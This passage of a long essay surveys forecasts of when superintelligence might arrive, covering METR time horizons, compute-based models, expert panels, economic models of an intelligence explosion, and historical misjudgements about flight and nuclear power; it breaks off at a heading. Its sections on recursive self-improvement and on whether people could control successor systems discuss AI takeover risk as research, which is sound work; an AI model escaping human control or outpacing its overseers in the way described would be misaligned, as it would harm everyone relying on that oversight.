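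If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap between them would matter little, because it is only five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate. Naam thinks real-world horizons grow much more slowly, and he may be right about the horizon at 80% success. But OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at lower success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The horizon could grow slowly at 80% success and quickly at lower rates if the agents are learning to do some long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Researchers may also give the agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

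METR's new open-ended tasks included designing new tests of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. METR staff judged none of the models' test designs useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, links these results to how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the successful ones, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

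Even a perfectly reliable system with a one-year horizon would not necessarily be superintelligent. The scale rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person, and a superintelligent machine could presumably do things that no person could do in any amount of time, so no point on the scale marks the arrival of superintelligence. People who use the trend to forecast superintelligence therefore usually add a second step, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up later progress.

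### Models of the computation needed

An older way to forecast the date is to estimate how much computation it takes to train a human-level system, and then when someone could afford it. The most influential attempt is Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which bases its estimate on the human brain. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

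One of Cotra's anchors is a human lifetime. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs about $10^{24}$ in its first 30 years, and training a machine might take a similar number. At the high end, training might have to repeat the work of evolution, which she put at about $10^{41}$ operations. She spread her probability over these and several intermediate anchors, then projected the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods and how much developers would spend.

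The wide range between the anchors translates into a much narrower range of dates, because computation grows exponentially. Suppose that the computation a developer can afford, after allowing for better training methods, grows tenfold every year. An error of a factor of ten in the requirement then moves the date by one year. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, so the choice between them moves the date by 17 years, and Cotra could not determine by experiment which was closer. Developers passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime figure, some years ago without reaching human level, so it was evidently too low.

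Sarma and colleagues give the model's original median as about 2050. Training methods then improved and spending grew faster than Cotra had assumed, and analysts who put newer trends into the same kind of model get central estimates of around 2030. An advantage of this approach is that critics can see and change every assumption. Its main weakness is the premise that enough computation, used roughly as it is now, will produce the abilities in question.

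The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", combines the two approaches. Its model tracks effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in method. The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the model, automated coding and research then speed up further progress.

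In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this use of METR's horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come faster than the last. The three now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. Doubling that excess makes them twice as fast as normal, and further doublings make them 3, 5 and 9 times as fast.

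The group's dates have moved a lot within a year:

- In December 2025 the model's central dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, reports.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.
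- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their biggest single source was a METR investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three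 months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simpler extrapolations, most of which land between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the methods share much of their evidence. Some of that evidence consists of employees' own estimates of how productive AI makes them, which could be much too high. They published quickly, warn of possible errors, and could not explain why their model had been so wrong. Anyone with the same evidence has reason to move their forecast earlier, but a model that has just missed by this much doesn't justify confidence in a particular year.

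Their result is also hard to reconcile with METR's open-ended tests, in which METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In the median run of their model that fits the acceleration, AI had already matched, by September 2026, a median researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth doing. The two results don't fully contradict each other, since METR tested public models in November, while Anthropic's acceleration comes from models it has not released. But one of the two estimates of AI judgement must be wrong, or that judgement must have improved a great deal in the latest models.

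### Panels, Metaculus and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel gave much later dates. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions about world events, gave a median of 2047, and experts gave 2050. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance on a date after 2065.

The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, although a system need only beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The panellists were also forecasting when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists, and a stubborn majority could delay that agreement by years. This makes the forecast date later, but the forecast also assumes that they agree before 2100, which makes it earlier. The experts gave that condition an 80% chance, so an overall probability of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional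 curve. A straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

The panel's forecasts of METR's benchmark are easier to check. The institute asked when an AI system would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so even a seven-month doubling time would reach eight hours in September 2027. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes, which METR published before the survey closed, the same doubling time would reach eight hours around February 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or, perhaps more likely, many of them did not extrapolate the trend. Their median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which Mythos Preview had nearly reached by 8 May.

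Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines nearly 2,000 answers to its main question about AGI. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The median had been 50 years away as recently as 2020, but over the year to February 2026 both dates moved two years later. Metaculus also asks about "weakly general AI", a lower bar, and in July 2026 the site listed a forecast of August 2028 for that question.

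80,000 Hours finds the definition in the main Metaculus question both too strict and too lax. A system has to show general robotic skill, so a program that could do any office job would fail, but a system could pass without being able to work on a long project or have a new scientific idea. Metaculus forecasters have a good record on short-term questions, but those who choose to answer this one tend to be unusually interested in AI.

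Company leaders give even earlier dates. In January 2025 they said AGI was two to five years away, or between 2027 and 2030. A year later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at Davos that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These people have seen unreleased systems, and 80,000 Hours judges them among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. They also need to raise money and rarely say what they mean by AGI. Amodei's forecast is specific enough to test, with a deadline of January 2027. OpenAI's figures for October show agents completing about a third of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks, which suggests that Amodei's forecast was too early. But OpenAI is a different company, and Anthropic has not published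 comparable detail.

### Why the dates differ

The table collects these estimates. Dates are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Forecast | What arrives | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, 50% success | Year-long software tasks | September 2028 to June 2030 | Doubling every 4 to 7 months continues |
| METR's trend, 80% success | Year-long software tasks | June 2029 to October 2031 | Same |
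| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Enough computation is sufficient |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Same |
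| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI passing four tests, including robotics | 2033 | None |
| Company leaders, January 2025 | AGI, usually undefined | 2027 to 2030 (not medians) | None stated |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | None stated |
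| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | No major disruption to science |

Only the December 2025 row is about superintelligence itself, though AI that beats top experts at virtually everything comes close. Much of the spread therefore exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but no robot that passes the Metaculus test until 2033, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might not agree that AGI exists until even later.

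Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates. Nobody has measured exactly how much of the spread comes from definitions, but a few comparisons hold the definition fixed. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had engaged much more with AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts must account for part of the 18-year difference, but probably not all of it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts an unusually unambiguous question, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance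 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Some of the disagreement is about whether current methods will keep improving. Yann LeCun thinks large language models are the wrong kind of system, because learning to predict text does not teach a machine how the physical world behaves or how to plan in it. If he is right, extrapolating their benchmark scores is little help in predicting when a different design will arrive. His argument would be more persuasive if he listed tasks that these models will never do, since they keep getting better at long programming tasks that seem to require planning.

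*METR Time Horizons* gives a more modest reason to expect a slowdown. Since 2024, developers have moved a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning. That share can grow quickly while it is small, but once it is large, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The faster trend should therefore fade in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects slower progress, partly because this kind of training is inefficient. A model may produce a very long answer and learn only whether it was right, whereas in ordinary training on text it learns something from every word. Even with such a slowdown, *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years until AGI.

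People who accept the same trend disagree about reliability. Naam thinks the remaining failures show how much real work differs from a benchmark, while Lifland and colleagues expect further progress to remove them. OpenAI's figures could support either view, because the agents' success rate depends so much on the task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

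Different assumptions about automated research probably account for most of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which the assumed speed of automation largely determines whether progress is gradual or sudden. If AI systems speed up AI research enough, a shortage of computing power delays the later steps by months instead of years. If they take over only the parts that a computer can check, human judgement still limits the pace, and the later dates become much more plausible.

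## From human-level machines to superintelligence

Most forecasts give a date for machines about as capable as people. The lead time to superintelligence also includes the transition from those machines to superintelligent ones, which could take months or decades. Its length depends mainly on how much AI research speeds up once machines can do it themselves.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good had the basic idea by the 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

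1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than people at designing machines.
4. People managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could produce a better machine.
5. That machine would be a better designer still, so the process would repeat, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

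Step 4 is implicit in Good's wording. His ultraintelligent machine is already a superintelligence, so strictly the argument is about what happens after the transition. To show that the transition itself could be short, the argument has to start from a weaker machine, one that does AI research about as well as a professional. Such a machine can't out-think its designers, but its owner can run a great many copies.

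Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many human researchers' work AI could do. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies, by comparison, employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

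The last step of Good's argument is the weakest. Each machine can design a better successor without causing the explosion that he thought would "unquestionably" follow. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, then after infinitely many redesigns it is only about 21% better than at the start. An explosion requires the improvements to stay the same size, or to come faster as they shrink.

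### Diminishing returns

Whether they would is partly a question about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to $A$, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour adds to the rate of discovery, and $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or equivalently if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows down even with every researcher automated.

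The paper uses average historical values of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With these values, each doubling of $A$ takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as it is now.

This calculation shows how short the transition could be, but it is a weak forecast. The same formula gives infinite progress after about 19 months, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at such extremes. The central estimates of $r$ for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1. If $r$ were 0.73, the lower end of one of those ranges, and $\beta$ were unchanged, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some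 of the progress attributed to researchers in the model may have come from more chips.

### Computing power, data and time

Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. Nobody has settled whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. It might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

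Training runs can also take three months or more, which limits how often a company can produce a new generation of models. It can still improve an existing model in the meantime. Data may limit progress more in fields such as biology, where a result can take months, than in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check answers immediately.

A single task that AI can't improve much can limit overall progress. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI rapidly exhausts the gains in one part of the work, and further gains then depend on progress in another.

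They also think that acceleration is more likely in tasks that are easy to check than in all tasks at once. A company might therefore get a machine that is far better than people at optimising algorithms and proving theorems but is not a superintelligence, because it is no better than people at negotiating a treaty or running a hospital.

### What the surveys found

Two sets of surveys have asked how long the transition would take. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", also starting from HLMI but defining it much more strictly. The table gives the median answers.

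| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This is true of their sample, but the people from the AGI conferences account for much of the 75%. The most-cited authors put the chance at 50% or less.

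A straight line between the two 2022 answers reaches 50% after about 24 years, which is longer than the 16 years left until 2042, the median date for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts survey. If these answers are right, the transition could easily take up most of the lead time. However, the respondents gave them before ChatGPT came out, and the question counted machines as "vastly better" even if they were only vastly cheaper. A machine that matched human doctors at a thousandth of the price would have qualified without being a superintelligence.

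In 2022, AI Impacts also asked its respondents how likely a version of the intelligence-explosion argument was to be broadly correct. Under this argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A third thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The split had been similar in 2016.

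### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) collected more recent and detailed opinions for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five came from other technology firms and non-profits.

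Seventeen participants described a similar path in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One student argued that a few ideas matter enormously while most are mediocre, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

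Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Besides company researchers' inside view and prior belief in the project, the interviews suggested other reasons for this difference. Company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, but their employers also have to impress investors. One participant said that people in universities who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. These pressures push in opposite directions, so the split alone doesn't show which side is better informed.

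Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues found many participants through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts by position, and the company–university comparison relies on that sorting. The groups are so small that a few doubtful classifications could change the comparison.

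### Whether the loop has begun

AI now does a lot of AI research. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, collect figures from AI companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

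The 26% is a share of the work, as rated by Anthropic's own models, and does not show how much faster the work went. If a quarter of a project took no time and the rest went at the old pace, the project would go only a third faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because agents may be doing jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, which fits the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's later investigation.

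A speed-up of 1.7 is large, but it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues use that term for acceleration that would continue without growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and examine the effect of one extra point.

Suppose that a model with one more point raises research effort by a fraction $x$. Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the authors assume that the extra effort eventually makes algorithms better by the same fraction. Past data suggest that this adds about $6.5x$ points to the index. The loop amplifies itself if the new gain is bigger than the original point, so the condition is

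$$6.5x > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 0.15.$$

Each point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave no speed-up at the start and a fourfold one at the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, research became about 9% more productive with each point. A 15% gain per point would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold.

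Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true speed-up was twofold, the gain was only about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect recent models to be adding more per point than earlier ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes a return to research of 1. Chan and colleagues report a range of 1.2 to 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%, although the two papers measure research effort differently. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but it can't rule one out for 2027.

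Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains are probably approaching the threshold but have not reached it. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham's paper for this, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Outsiders can check only a small part of the process. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked a commercial AI system to train a language model from scratch, without telling it how. The system did this smoothly and then found ways to improve the model, which was still far weaker than the system itself. The test shows that AI can carry out many of the steps, but not that it can design a successor better than itself.

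### Why human-level machines would be a poor signal

People could wait for human-level machines to arrive before working on the safety problem if the transition then took 30 years, but not if it took 17 months. Waiting is a problem even if a short transition is far from certain, since the median answer in the 2022 survey was a 10% chance that it would take two years or less.

The signal might also come late or go unnoticed. Superintelligence could arrive before HLMI, because HLMI includes physical work. AI research happens mostly on computers, and companies have strong reasons to automate it first. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. Waiting for progress to speed up visibly may not work either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*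 (2026) presents a model in which feedback from AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

The best reply is that safety research would speed up too. If AI systems can do a decade of research in a year, some of it could be on how to control their successors. Conitzer welcomes the help but doubts that people could hand over the whole job, because their last piece of safety work would be making sure, before the handover, that the automated safety researcher was itself safe. Chan and colleagues add that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and much of that time goes on negotiation and construction, which faster research would do little to shorten.

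## Scientists who said flight and nuclear energy were far off

Human-level machines might be a poor signal that superintelligence is near, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell both doubt that leading scientists would see it coming a few years ahead. Between them they cite flight and nuclear energy, which eminent people called impossible or remote shortly before somebody achieved them. The stories are mostly true, but retellings tend to leave out details that change what the stories are evidence for.

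### Flight

In September 1901 Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require the discovery of "some new metal or some new force". He expected the first successful flying machine to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

His main argument was geometrical. If a designer enlarges a machine without changing its shape, its weight grows with the cube of its length $L$ and its wing area with the square, so

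$$\frac{\text{weight}}{\text{wing area}} \propto \frac{L^3}{L^2} = L.$$

A flying machine twice as long weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. Lift also grows with the square of the speed, though, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb accepted that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, but he could not see how anyone would land at that speed. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine had about five times as much wing area and flew at an airspeed of roughly 45 feet a second, which made landing far easier.

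In the sentence people usually quote against him, he wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and force could carry people long distances through the air, which he considered as well demonstrated as any physical fact. Writers often present this as a forecast from just before the first flight, but Today in Science History, a website of dated quotations, traces it to the same 1906 book. By the time the book came out, the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, in a plane made of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine.

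Newcomb was also less dismissive than his reputation suggests. The book chapter drew mainly on an essay he published on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In the essay he called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people cross between continents faster than a bird. In the book he weakened this to "not impossible". He claimed only that people could not fly with what they already had, not that they never would. But The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (October 1908) reported that he still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

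On 7 October 1903 an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the New York Times published a famously bad forecast in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which put a working machine one million to ten million years away. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. The title of EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) gives its count of the days by which they beat the lower estimate.

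The writer reached his figures by supposing that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a wingless one ten thousand. He then multiplied both by a thousand for mathematicians and mechanics, without giving a reason. He was a journalist making fun of a public failure, so his figures are very weak evidence of what experts believed. The newspaper was serious about the underlying advice, though. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) records that another editorial, on 10 December, urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money. However, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a contemporary article, presented the newspapers' ridicule as more regrettable than the failed launch.

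Wilbur Wright's forecast is better evidence, because nobody knew more about the problem. In a speech to the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. He added that he had avoided making predictions ever since. *Great Aviation Quotes* reprints the speech.

The number is less certain than the story suggests, because Wilbur was recalling a private remark seven years later, in an acceptance speech where it made a good joke. Orville's biographer Fred Kelly reports that Wilbur said "a thousand years" instead. In both versions, Wilbur was discouraged after the 1901 trials, in which the brothers' glider produced far less lift than published tables had led them to expect. But he had not concluded that flight was impossible. In May 1900 he had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to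 man" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). In autumn 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel, found that the tables were unreliable, and made their own, and within months they saw the problem quite differently.

In a 1909 deposition, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright recalled that people used flight as "the standard of impossibility". The brothers' secrecy then led many to doubt that they had flown at all, according to Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, *Scientific American* declared only in May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" of their claims. For more than four years after the brothers first flew, a well-informed reader could have thought powered flight was still to come.

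### Nuclear energy

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the next day's *Times* report of the speech. Rutherford said that bombarding atoms with protons might sometimes release much more energy than the protons supplied, but on average would not. He called the method "very poor and inefficient", and said that anyone who hoped to get power by transforming atoms "was talking moonshine".

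Rutherford was right about proton beams. A nucleus is tiny and repels protons, so almost all of them miss. If each successful hit released 100 times the proton's energy, but only one proton in a hundred million succeeded, the beam would return a millionth of the energy put into it. No power station has ever worked this way, and Backreaction calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in context. That is a little generous, because Rutherford drew a conclusion about every method, at least as *The Times* reported it, from reasoning that covered only one.

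The report annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee living in London. While waiting to cross Southampton Row, he thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. Eighty doublings would split about $10^{24}$ nuclei. In *Human Compatible*, Russell emphasizes that the idea came less than 24 hours after Rutherford's speech. That is possible, but the date rests on Szilard's recollections decades later, which do not clearly establish the day.

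Szilard had thought of a mechanism but knew of no element that would work. He filed a patent in 1934 and spent years looking for such an element. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), by December 1938 Szilard was so discouraged that he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that neutrons split uranium. This episode supports Yudkowsky and Russell better than the moonshine remark does, because the idea's strongest believer nearly gave up on it just as Hahn and Strassmann made the discovery he needed.

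The first self-sustaining chain reaction came on 2 December 1942, over nine years after Rutherford's speech. A nuclear reactor first supplied electricity to a public grid in 1954. A prediction in 1933 that nuclear power was two decades away would have been almost exactly right.

Rutherford may also have been more worried than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. Jenkin's evidence includes Rutherford's private advice to Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, to keep an eye on the matter. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared the energy might be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

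This is good evidence that he took the possibility seriously, but weaker evidence that he set out to mislead. He had a more ordinary reason to dismiss the idea in public. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that after his laboratory split the atom in 1932, a newspaper claimed on his authority that the world's electrical power might be multiplied by 160. A scientist can find such coverage embarrassing and still think the matter worth watching. In either case, his public statement was a poor guide to how probable he privately thought it was.

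Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before Enrico Fermi supervised the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. The source is again Szilard, whose account Rhodes reproduces. Early in 1939, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons, and that a chain reaction might then follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it, and that he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

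Yudkowsky's 90% therefore follows from Fermi's ten per cent, and it may even be too low if the ten per cent referred only to the release of neutrons. But "90% confident that it was impossible" suggests a settled judgement, whereas Fermi was guessing at a quantity that nobody had measured and that he was already preparing to measure. By March, experiments at Columbia, including his own, had shown that splitting uranium does release neutrons, about two each time. Fermi also gave no date, and the chain reaction came nearly four years after his estimate, not three. Yudkowsky mentions a later remark in which Fermi supposedly put nuclear power 50 years off, but says he has lost the citation, so the remark is best disregarded.

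### The argument from these cases

Yudkowsky's general claim is that key developments very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists in the inner circle. Russell's version is that people cannot insure against a catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity", as Russell puts it in his 2019 article. The argument has roughly this form:

1. Leading experts have judged a technology impossible or decades away when it was only a few years away.
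2. They did so because they could not see how to do it, and not being able to see how feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty.
3. AI researchers who call superintelligence distant are relying on the same feeling.
4. Their saying so therefore does not rule out a near date.

Without the journalist, the first premise has fewer supporting cases than it seems to. Newcomb was not an engineer. Rutherford spoke nine years before the event, and only if the event is the chain reaction. That leaves Wilbur Wright and Fermi, experts who were pessimistic within four years of success, and Szilard, who lost heart. Two or three cases are enough to support the premise as worded, which says only that this has happened, but not to show that it happens "very often".

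The second premise seems right, and Wilbur's wind tunnel and Fermi's neutron count illustrate it. Each man's estimate depended on one unknown and changed within months once he had measured it. Yudkowsky adds that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, whereas most experts judge by what they know themselves. The years of doubt about the Wrights support his point. But leading researchers can also be too optimistic. Langley was as much of an insider as anyone in 1903, and he expected his machine to fly.

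The third premise is the most open to challenge. It fits a researcher who says "decades" because today's systems seem stupid to her, but not one who extrapolates a measured trend or estimates how much computation is needed, since those methods give dates that other people can check. Yudkowsky complains that most confident statements about distant AI aren't based on any such method. He separately attributes researchers' willingness to make them to social pressure.

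A technology can also look decades away until just before it arrives, even when forecasters reason correctly. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened before. The average wait is then 20 years, even on the eve of the breakthrough. A forecaster would be correct to give that average, but she should also give about a 23% chance of arrival within five years. Forecasters like Newcomb went wrong by treating a long expected wait as near certainty that nothing would happen soon.

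### The cases nobody retells

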